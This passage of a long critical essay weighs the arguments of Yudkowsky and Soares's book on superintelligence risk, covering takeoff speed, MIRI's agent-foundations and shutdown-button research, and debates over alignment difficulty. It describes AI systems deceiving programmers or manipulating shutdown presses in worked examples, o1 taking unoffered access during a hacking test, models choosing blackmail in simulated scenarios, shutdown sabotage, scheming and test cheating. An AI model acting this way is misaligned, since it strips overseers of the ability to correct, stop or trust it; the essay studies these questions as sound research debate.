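Speed matters more to the claim that nobody could stop the AI. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to notice trouble, and one company's AI would probably have rivals of similar ability. Those rivals might expose it or hold it back, but they might also cooperate with it against humans if none of them shared human goals. A slow takeoff would therefore improve people's chances without making them safe. Yudkowsky avoided this difficulty in his two-year FOOM scenario by assuming that one secret project would stay ahead.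 That assumption is harder to make now than in 2008, because several well-known companies sell similar systems to the public.

The most important claim is "one shot", which can mean two things. In one sense, it means that there will be a first time that an AI could take over if it wanted to, which is true in any takeoff, fast or slow. For comparison, suppose a shop owner counts the till every evening for three years and it is never short, then goes abroad and gives the cashier sole control of the shop's bank account. The owner can only find out whether she would steal when she could get away with it by giving her the chance, and if she does steal the money, there is no second try. This is true however slowly the owner came to trust her.

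But the authors also need the earlier tests to be nearly worthless as a guide. If the owner had given the cashier slightly more freedom each year and checked afterwards, three honest years would be real evidence about the fourth. They would be poor evidence if she knew which evenings the owner was counting, or if having the whole account tempted her in a way that the till never did. Applied to AI, the strong version of "one shot" requires either a system that can recognise tests and behave well in them, or a break in how it thinks or what it can do. It does not require the change to happen quickly.

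Collier is therefore right that the argument as she describes it is missing something. The authors need to show that lessons from weaker systems will fail at the point where they matter. Yudkowsky is right that the argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would strengthen it considerably, because having little time to learn would make this failure more likely.

### When AI works on AI

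Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he expected the real FOOM once an AI was smart enough to do AI theory as human researchers do, for instance well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on AI. Today's systems can explain most of such a textbook, and the companies that make them use them to write code for their successors. No system has yet gained a large lead over all the others within weeks.

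He could fairly answer that explaining a theory is easier than inventing a better one. But he had imagined an AI that would become much better than people at programming once it had a kind of sense for code, like people's sense of sight. Christiano argued in the 2022 discussion that AI was learning to program much as people do, with the same tools, and that its programming was improving alongside its other abilities. If so, AI will help a little with AI research before it helps a lot, and people will see the feedback loop forming.

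People can easily overestimate how much this help speeds things up. Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can do 80% of the work instantly. The other 20% still takes people two months, so the project goes only five times as fast, however good the AI is at its share. A company may truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code and still have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to decide which result to believe.

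Even a large speed-up need not sustain itself. Suppose the latest model took twelve months to develop and the next one will take twice as much work, because the easiest ideas are used up. If the latest model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next one will take 16 months. If each model after that also needs twice the work and speeds up research by the same factor, the following one will take over 21 months. Progress slows even though every model speeds up research. If each model makes research three times as fast instead, the next two will take 8 months and a little over 5, and development times will keep shrinking. When the work doubles with each model, development times shrink only if each model more than doubles the speed of research.

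To test Yudkowsky's theory, then, we would need to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, compared with how much harder the next has become to develop. The share of the work that AI does is at best a rough guide to this. Faster improvement in AI isn't enough evidence either, because companies have also been spending far more on chips and researchers. Some of the acceleration would have happened without any help from AI, and that part would end when spending stopped growing.

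Christiano thought that *k* was probably already above 1 for the industry as a whole, including its people and profits, and that the interesting question was how quickly the gains fed back into further progress. Soares still expected a threshold. An industry that speeds up steadily over several years would fit Christiano's view better, but it would not refute Soares, who could say that the threshold was still ahead. Soares said he found it hard to predict the field's near-term achievements, and asked Christiano to describe particular experiments whose results he could guess instead.

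## Agent foundations and what became of the research

If people get only one try at building a superintelligence, they have to understand it first. From 2013, MIRI sought that understanding through the mathematics of agent foundations and did little work on the AI systems of the day.

### Why the mathematics came first

At the 2013 strategy meeting, whose transcript is on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a finished AI safe. He also worried about an AI that rewrites its own code, because one bad change could alter its goals and every later version would inherit the mistake. He did not believe that statistical testing could raise the chance of success even to 90%.

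Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the meeting, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

Soares later gave a broader reason, which he called "deconfusion". He wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that even the best mathematicians of 1700 talked nonsense about infinity, while a student today can avoid it by learning concepts that others worked out in between. He thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. MIRI therefore hoped its theorems would let later developers see the problem clearly, but didn't expect them to tell anyone how to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the situation to people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's laws.

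### The 2014 agenda and its results

Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the programme in a 2014 paper, which the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* describes as written mainly for a technical audience. Textbook theories of rational choice usually put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI is a small part of the world, has to reason about itself, and may build other AIs. By 2018 MIRI had divided its work into five areas, and each year a researcher predicted how much progress it would make in every area, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*.

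One problem was whether an AI can trust its successor. An AI that acts only when it can prove the action is safe might want to build a better AI with the same rule and the same logic. It would have to prove that whatever the new AI proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

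MIRI's best-known theorem-proving success was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. It requires far too much computation to be practical. Soares called it an "interesting hint" about how such reasoning could work, not a full answer.

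### The shutdown button

The agenda also covered corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied a very small version of the problem. An agent takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then takes another action. The agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and always picks the action with the highest expected score. The score depends on how well the agent does its normal job if the programmers don't press the button, and on whether it shuts down if they do.

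The trouble is that the agent can use its first action to make a press more or less likely. In an invented example, an AI that runs a warehouse scores 100 for a normal day's work, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It could spend part of the morning hiding its mistakes, which would lower the chance of a press to 10%, or frightening the staff, which would raise it to 90%. Either action would reduce the day's score to 90.

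| Score for shutting down | Expected score if it works normally | If it hides mistakes | If it frightens staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

The AI does best by deceiving its programmers into leaving it running if the shutdown score is 20, and by scaring them into pressing the button if it is 200. It works normally only if the two scores are close. In this example, any shutdown score between 77.5 and 102.5 is close enough, because manipulation takes 10 points off the AI's score. If it took off only 1 point, the safe range would shrink to between 97.75 and 100.25.

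This reasoning is not specific to shutdown. The LessWrong post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses casino examples to explain that a gambler who could win either of two unequal prizes will pay to improve the odds of winning the larger one.

An obvious repair is to set both scores at 100, but they won't stay equal. If the warehouse wins a large contract, the AI can expect more than 100 from carrying on and will gain by protecting itself from the button. If a delivery goes missing, it can expect less and will gain by getting someone to press it. The paper therefore tests a correction that keeps adjusting, based on a technique called utility indifference that Stuart Armstrong, one of its authors, had developed. If *a* is the agent's first action, the correction added to the shutdown score is:

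*f(a)* = (expected normal score if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected shutdown score if someone presses, given *a*)

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. That total is 90 if it hides its mistakes and 100 if it works normally, so it will never give up even a fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely. When someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because the correction is already fixed by then and shutting down still gives the best remaining score.

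### Why the repair is incomplete

Soares and colleagues found two faults in it. One is that the agent has no reason to keep its ability to shut down properly. In their example, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, which ought to stop safely when someone presses the button. Suppose that adding this feature lowers the agent's expected score for normal work from 100 to 99, and that the shutdown score is 0 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it keeps going. With the feature, the correction is 99, so the agent expects 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without the feature, the correction is 1,100, which cancels the penalty, so the agent expects 100 either way. It therefore leaves the feature out, however large the penalty.

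The other fault is that the correction can reward the agent for having its button pressed after bad news. For example, the agent might score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press too. The agent therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm, though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that can't reach its own button could get the same result by doing something alarming whenever its plans go badly, so that people shut it down.

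The authors thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second fault. They were less hopeful about the first, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. Armstrong's version avoids that fault, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles. The authors left the problem "wide-open", and stressed that they didn't expect to fit real machines with such buttons. The button was a simple test of whether anyone understood how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction.

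### From published papers to private research

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work alongside agent foundations, seeking an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for powerful AI, one that people could understand from the beginning. Unlike the earlier research, this involved writing a lot of software. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

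Soares worried mainly that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Some discoveries carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers any faster. But probability theory helped researchers develop modern machine learning, and nobody could have predicted that when the theory was new. Soares also said that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in private, and that explaining half-finished ideas took time away from having better ones. He expected the secrecy to bring fewer recruits, less outside criticism and more difficulty raising money.

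He was optimistic about the new work itself. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

Two years later he reported that it had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the work was too slow to finish before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new ideas. MIRI spent about $7.7 million that year, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2024, and its team was at its largest.

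This statement was about the newer project and did not mean the end of agent foundations. MIRI was still publishing mathematical work on agency, and it named two new theories in that field as its most interesting public results of the year. It remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others were pursuing and did not expect to join them.

Agent foundations lost its central place more gradually, as MIRI's leaders stopped expecting any technical research to succeed in time. In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By then MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, though it still supported a small amount of technical research.

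### What the book and the supplement say about it

In the printed book, Yudkowsky and Soares mention two decades of technical research and say that humanity could not engineer its way to safety in time. They do not use the shutdown problem in their argument. On the supplement's page *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, they introduce it as one of the deep obstacles to alignment that they "didn't have space to address" in the book.

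The supplement retells the problem as a conversation with a computer scientist whose every fix creates a new fault, then describes the workshops where MIRI looked for a solution. The mathematicians who came included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody had a really good idea. The supplement offers this failure as evidence that alignment is hard, arguing that difficulties in such simple models suggest difficulties in real AI because the extra complications of the real world "don't make the problem easier".

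An earlier draft may have put this more strongly. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, a LessWrong post, Raemon (2025), who worked on the supplement's website, recalls a passage but could no longer find it; it may have been deleted or moved. The current version of the post reconstructs the key sentence from memory: the technical intuitions MIRI gained from this research were the real reason for its particularly strong confidence that the problem is hard. Raemon thinks the paragraph probably belonged in the printed book. This is one person's memory, and Yudkowsky and Soares may have cut the sentence because they disagreed with it. If it was accurate, though, the book leaves out the main reason for their confidence.

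### Hard problem or wrong approach

A failed attempt to solve a problem is stronger evidence that the problem is extremely hard if the attempt would probably have succeeded on a manageable one. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be manageable or extremely hard, and gives a small institute a 30% chance of solving it in the first case and 2% in the second. When the institute fails, they should raise their probability that the problem is extremely hard from 50% to only 58%. If they had given the institute a 90% chance of solving a manageable problem, that probability should rise to 91%. If the institute's assumptions had ruled out success in either case, it should stay at 50%.

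MIRI's own descriptions favour a low figure. The supplement concedes that the world has put far less effort into corrigibility than into string theory, so the workshops left much of the subject unexplored. But its authors can reply that they also learned from how the attempts failed. One repair after another gave the agent a new reason to interfere with the button, which suggests a common cause.

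Independent work supports the view that MIRI's researchers did not simply miss an easy answer. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown button presses, even when they have to give something up to do so. Others are still working on the problem more than ten years after MIRI's paper. Nayebi (2026), for example, starts from that paper's five requirements for a corrigible agent.

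Thornley also presents the theorems as a guide to a solution, since a designer can look for a way to build an agent that breaks one of the conditions. That is compatible with the opposing view that MIRI's framing made the problem harder. A commenter under Raemon's post argued that MIRI's models assume an agent with a fixed utility function, kept separate from its beliefs, and that this makes the problem somewhere between hard to think about and unsolvable. People, companies and language models don't fit that description well. Another commenter defended the theory as the best available, and compared rejecting it to rejecting Newton's theory of gravity because it isn't perfect. A third answered that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for when a mind will behave like a utility maximiser.

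The critics' objection also weakens the supplement's claim that real complications never help. For example, an engineer who models a bridge as perfectly rigid may conclude that any earthquake will crack it, while a more realistic model that lets the steel bend could show that the bridge will survive. Soares and colleagues allowed for something like this in the 2015 paper, writing that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether and that the eventual theory would quite likely look nothing like theirs. MIRI's defenders have to show that a very capable AI would come to resemble the agents in the paper, even if present systems don't.

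Some critics blame the researchers' judgement more than their theory. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* complained that some of the first people to think about alignment had followed their own intellectual tastes and dismissed everyone else's work, and that when they made no progress, they kept dismissing it instead of trying something different. The complaint is partly unfair, since MIRI did try something different in 2017. But the new project avoided gradient descent, the method companies were using to build AI, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether people can make AI built that way safe.

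Outsiders can't judge the 2017 project's failure for themselves. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, because of MIRI's secrecy, nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some areas or why it failed. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the shutdown button and look for a better fix, but for the 2017 project readers have only Soares's summary. He named three possible causes of the failure without choosing among them, and only one, the difficulty of the subject, would directly support the book's case.

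In the comments under MIRI's 2025 appeal, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team's work "a slam dunk at the time" because it produced a lot of good research and ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was also the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". Those dates are later than most of the project Soares wrote off in December 2020, so the employee may have meant the work that followed it.

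Whether "slam dunk" is fair depends on what the work was for. The corrigibility paper succeeded in replacing vague worries with precise problems, and people still use its definitions. But if the goal was to make superintelligence safe in time, MIRI itself says that its efforts failed. The employee's praise is also some evidence that the programme wasn't simply a mistake, since a badly chosen theory would be less likely to stay useful to other researchers.

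In the printed book, the authors don't ask readers to weigh any of this. Raemon thinks people are right to be wary of such confidence about something that has never happened, unless the authors explain where it comes from. Raemon would have preferred them to admit that their level of confidence is strange, point readers to the research behind it, and add that readers needn't share that confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless.

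## The difficulty of alignment

MIRI's mathematical work mostly dealt with agents whose goals someone had already written down. To argue that a real superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why its goals would be wrong. Their explanation combines four claims that appeared at different times. Each could be true without the others, and today's AI systems provide evidence about only some of them.

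### Four claims and their dates

One claim is that human values are complex. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of it is "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a 2007 blog post about a machine that grants wishes exactly as someone states them. A person whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the machine throws her out. The person also wanted her to survive unhurt, and would need a very long list to specify everything else that mattered.

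Power is also useful for nearly all goals. An AI that proves theorems and one that sells umbrellas could both do more with extra computers, and neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", though Yudkowsky had discussed an example in 2001.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk contains an early form of the claim that training may instil goals other than the ones it rewards. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise happy faces and voices and to value what they recognised. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett,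 Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*).

Finally, an AI's values may change as it improves itself. Collier dates this claim to 2006, when Yudkowsky expected a sudden and extreme shift during takeoff. In a milder version, the goal stays the same and only the AI's options change. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI built to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. Once it is smarter, it suggests giving them heroin, and when the programmers forbid that, it looks for a way to make people's brains produce something similar. It also learns to hide such plans, because the programmers would change its goal if they knew.

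The claim about power partly conflicts with the claim about changing values. An AI that wants to prove theorems has a reason not to change that goal or let anyone else change it, because it would prove fewer theorems with a different goal. Its values will therefore probably change mainly while it is not yet capable enough to protect them.

### What Yudkowsky hoped in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took the danger seriously but was far more hopeful than he is now. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, that AI might pass the human level very quickly, and that a cautious designer should assume nobody could restrain it by force. He then explained, at nearly book length, how to design a benevolent AI.

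In 2001 Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. The story is now a standard illustration of why a harmless goal can be deadly, but Yudkowsky attributed it to an imaginary sceptic, whom he tried to answer. He wrote that everyone who hears the story can tell that the AI is behaving badly, because people have complicated mental machinery for judging such things. If someone could build an AI that fully understood that machinery, there might be "no need for design compromises".

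Six years before the post about wishes, Yudkowsky already thought human values were complex, but he hoped an AI could learn them. He warned readers against giving up hope too early. In the table of contents he put a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective Support", apparently to show which policies he opposed and which he favored. He and Soares now want governments to ban the work altogether.

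This fits the dates the printed book gives for his change of mind. *Creating Friendly AI* reads like the work of someone who saw the problem and expected to solve it.

### Understanding values and caring about them

Yudkowsky's hope for an AI that fully understands human judgement is relevant to a later dispute about what MIRI expected. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant, even when they put it badly. Some critics said MIRI had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and that GPT-4 had proved MIRI wrong.

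In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a narrower claim and repeatedly asked readers not to confuse it with the broader one. He agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand people. But he argued that MIRI had also thought it hard to produce a function, meaning a procedure a computer can run, that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that only understands values might lie about them or keep quiet. With a function, anyone could look up an outcome's rating and could in principle build an AI to maximise that rating. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing such a function, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. He concluded that this part of alignment was easier than MIRI had said, even if nobody knew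 how to make an AI care about the answers.

His evidence includes MIRI's own examples. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. *The Value Learning Problem*, also by Soares, says that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that the program might fit human intentions badly. In both passages the machine follows the goal it has, and the difficulty is in stating that goal.

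Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, complexity matters because it makes a goal harder to put into an AI's preferences, and putting it into the AI's predictions is a separate and much easier task. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, where even excellent bearings would not address the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to his 2007 post to explain that it was about what an AI would have to prefer, not what it could predict.

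According to the book, Yudkowsky only began to suspect around 2001 that a superintelligence might understand what is good without acting on it, so the date 1996 can apply only to prediction.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI supported Yudkowsky's answer with older texts. According to MIRI's first technical agenda, from 2014, people who build an AI that can work out what they intended must also build it to pursue that. The agenda compares such an AI to people, who understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but use contraception anyway. The abstract of Soares's paper, in the version Bensinger quoted, contains a similar warning about machines that understand their designers' intentions.

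These texts disprove the cruder accusation, since MIRI did say long before GPT-4 that understanding is not enough. They do not fully rebut Barnett's argument, since he had agreed with this point from the start. Bensinger admitted that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing. He also questioned what anyone gains by asking an AI about human values when they could already ask a human. Barnett replied that having the function inside a computer was considerably more useful. Another commenter thought that many people in the field, not only MIRI, had changed their minds about this between 2007 and 2023.

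Part of the remaining disagreement is about what happens when an AI searches hard for whatever the function rates highest. Suppose the function rates a million possible plans and mistakenly gives a perfect score to ten disasters, while every good plan scores slightly less. Someone picking plans at random would choose a disaster about once in 100,000 tries, but an AI that always picks the top score would choose one every time. A function can therefore agree with ordinary people almost always and still be dangerous to maximise. Barnett is more optimistic because he thinks that judging a plan tends to be easier than devising one, and that supervisors can use other software to help them check.

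In a statement that Barnett quotes, Soares instead places most of the difficulty in pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all. If developers can't influence how a goal turns out, even a simple one made up of only 20 yes-or-no choices will come out right about once in a million times. Under that assumption, people would be in trouble even if their values were simple, and GPT-4's grasp of values hardly helps. But the stories about wishes and brooms would then be a poor introduction to the main problem, because in them the machine pursues exactly the goal that someone gives it.

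MIRI was wrong about when AI would learn to use language. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he praised the line. Bensinger has said that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early, for example before it could match humans at science in general. In the discussion under Barnett's post, a critic told Yudkowsky that this error mattered because developers now have AI that understands human concepts long before they have superintelligence, and could, for instance, make an AI reason in English that people can read. A defender replied that MIRI had tried this kind of research itself, but that having a promising research direction is not the same as solving a major part of the problem.

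A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Yudkowsky, closely matches the statement about deep learning that one of his defenders remembered but could not find. He saw the rise of deep learning as a huge blow to his hopes for alignment, and the possibility that language models would be central as only a small gain.

### Sydney and o1

The printed book ties some of these claims to the behaviour of real systems, including Sydney, the Bing persona whose jealous outburst in 2023 Collier found too human to count as alien. Yudkowsky and Soares mention other Sydney incidents in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement. When a user asked for *Avatar* showtimes, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, and its replies became increasingly angry. It also threatened to kill Seth Lazar, an Australian professor.

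These conversations confirm that a large company can train a system that behaves in ways the company plainly did not want. They do not show what Sydney was trying to achieve, if anything, and outbursts in separate conversations with different people are weak evidence of a lasting goal. Sydney learned from text that contains plenty of jealous lovers and stubborn arguers, so it may have been continuing each conversation in a familiar style.

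The book also uses o1 as an example, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI tested its hacking ability by asking it to find a secret on another computer. According to stas-in-ops (2024), a blog that refers readers to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* for details, the model tried and failed to connect to the target. It then searched the network and found a control system that someone had set up carelessly. It still couldn't repair the target, so it used the control system to start a new copy of the target that printed the secret.

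Yudkowsky and Soares write that o1 "went hard" and "behaved as if it wanted to succeed". The blogger cipher, who reviewed the book, objected that people read determination into a move only after it has won. Nobody says that a weather model wants to beat human forecasters, and o1 may have been lucky. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the point about language, because they describe this tenacity as a property of winning moves, not of a mind. The objection about luck is stronger, but further tests could settle it. A system that finds a workaround by chance one time in 20 would get past three unrelated obstacles in a row only once in 8,000 attempts, so luck would not explain it if o1 did this regularly.

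The episode supports the claim about power, though only on a very small scale, because o1 took access that nobody had offered it and that helped with its task. It is not evidence that training had given o1 the wrong goal, because the model was trying to do what its testers asked.

The book warns of a system that persistently pursues a goal nobody intended, which neither Sydney nor o1 demonstrates. Sydney behaved in ways its makers did not want but showed little persistence, while o1 persisted at a task people had given it. Even so, cipher finished the book convinced that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence, but thought the book should have said more about the specific difficulties of alignment and less about what language models want.

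### The longer list online

The supplement has more evidence, mostly from 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares list an early version of one model that schemed against its testers, another model that cheated on programming tasks and did so again after apologising, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives", in which an AI pursues a mixture of strange things that usually coincide with being helpful.

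The authors' strongest evidence for their past predictions is that chatbots sometimes encourage users' delusions. A chatbot will say, if asked, that it is harmful to encourage a person who is losing touch with reality, but it may still do so over a long conversation with such a person. This resembles MIRI's 2014 description of machines that understand what their makers intend and do something else. The authors also allow for a less worrying explanation, that the model has trouble using in one setting what it knows in another.

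Simulated tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports tests of 16 models from several developers in invented workplace scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail when they needed it to pursue their goals, and acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning. The claim about power would lead one to expect this. But Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The results can still be sound. They show that models are capable of such behaviour, but give little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

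Another experiment's apparent confirmation of a prediction weakened after further study. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down, and noted that Omohundro had predicted this in 2008. Neel Nanda and a colleague investigated and concluded that the models were confused about whether to put the task or the shutdown first. When they made the instructions clearer, the resistance disappeared. A defender of the original result answered that in Palisade's own tests some models had resisted despite many explicit instructions about which came first.

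A forum critic argued that when an AI is hard to control, MIRI's supporters tend to say their principles predicted it, but when someone finds a simpler explanation, they say the principles were only ever about superintelligence. Another participant replied that these experiments are things to watch for and provide some evidence, but don't justify strong conclusions. That standard is reasonable, but it allows less confidence than the book's title expresses.

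### Whether evidence counts only when it helps

Collier makes a similar complaint about the book as a whole, calling its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She says that Yudkowsky and Soares cite facts when these support them and otherwise retreat to pure reason. Her example is chapter 5, where they argue that an AI with strange purposes would have no use for a world full of flourishing people. They say they could end the chapter there, but go on to answer five objections, such as that the AI might find people useful as workers, trading partners or pets. Collier points out that people had raised all five by 2008.

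Collier also thinks the authors are in a difficult position. They have to discuss today's AI, because the best reason to expect superintelligence is that AI is already impressive and keeps improving. Yet according to her, they do not believe that studying today's AI can teach anyone anything about the danger.

In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "worth studying", though "noisy sources of evidence". They warn that lessons from these models may not carry over, because an AI might redesign itself or a new method might replace the current ones.

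They also give a reason to treat good and bad behaviour differently. Companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot with strange drives would usually seem friendly too. Suppose a truly friendly AI behaves well in 99% of conversations and one with strange drives in 95%. A good conversation then favours friendliness by only 99 to 95, while a bad one favours strange drives by 5 to 1. The authors are therefore right to pay more attention to bad conversations.

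But the good conversations still count, because small pieces of evidence add up. With these figures, 100 good conversations in a row would favour friendliness by about 60 to 1 if each were an independent test. They aren't independent, because most ordinary conversations are alike, and few would lead a badly aligned system to behave differently from a friendly one. Even so, readers can't tell from a list of bad cases which theory is better unless they also know how common such cases are and whether they become rarer as developers respond to them. The list omits this kind of information, such as Collier's point that hostility like Sydney's had almost vanished by 2025.

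### Whether the thesis can fail

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues went further and argued that no evidence could count against the thesis. They run Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. They complained that the chapter containing the book's main argument for misalignment spends about 800 words on a conversation between imaginary aliens and over 1,400 on an invented AI company, but presents almost no research on real systems.

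They find all the cases in the supplement distinctly human. They argue that a theory of "human drives" explains the list better than one of alien drives, because people flatter, cheat and hold hateful opinions. A reader disagreed, calling the evidence fairly weak but meaningful, and said that some of the behaviour would be morally incomprehensible to many people.

A very powerful AI with familiar motives, such as human vanity or cruelty, could still do terrible harm. But as another reader observed, this is a different argument from the book's. The forum essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that image-recognition systems can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make, and that AI with alien motives might be similar. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but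 agrees that relying on such an AI to turn down opportunities for power would be extremely dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like upbringing. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

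Direct control over the weights does not guarantee alignment, because different weights can fit the same training. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander imagined parents punishing a small child for stealing a cookie. The child might learn never to steal, or to avoid stealing only when someone will notice. Alexander suggested that a child too young to avoid getting caught might settle on "never steal" and keep to it for life. Yudkowsky answered that the Soviet Union had tried to reshape people by conditioning and had failed, because people have innate instincts. This answer supports his position less than it seems to, because a network starts without human instincts that would resist its training, though it also lacks the sympathy that parents can build on.

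Barnett and colleagues argue against dismissing an AI's good behaviour by comparing the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues think people should give friendly AI the same benefit of the doubt. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove. People trust the coworker because they know a great deal about other people, and because nobody trained the coworker to seem generous. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has similar knowledge of AI.

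The charge is stronger when applied to the authors' record. Barnett and colleagues say that the authors did not anticipate language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, but have since maintained that their theories were always compatible with both. The 2014 agenda shows that the authors did not invent the distinction between understanding and caring after the fact. But it contained no prediction of how a chatbot would behave, so it earns them little credit under the supplement's own scoring rule.

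An older and more specific MIRI prediction appears on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. It says that an AI that understands it is a program running on a computer will by default look for ways to avoid being shut down. The forum critic thought that leading models already understood this about themselves by late 2025, and doubted that anyone would find one trying to hack its developer to avoid retirement. Someone replied that a sensible AI would know such an attempt would fail, so it wouldn't try. The reply may be correct, but it makes the theory consistent with the evidence whether or not an AI resists shutdown.

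Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who shares MIRI's view that the hard part is getting powerful AI to care reliably about human preferences, proposed a better test. In the discussion of Barnett's 2023 post, he wrote that he would change his mind to some extent if developers made language models that nobody could "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their rules), without filtering inputs or outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no company has managed to prevent jailbreaking, and they treat what jailbroken models do as a sign of what lies beneath their friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues would not accept continued failure as evidence for the book, because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligence would face people who choose its inputs to trip it up.

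## How reviewers judged the account, and whether a track record matters

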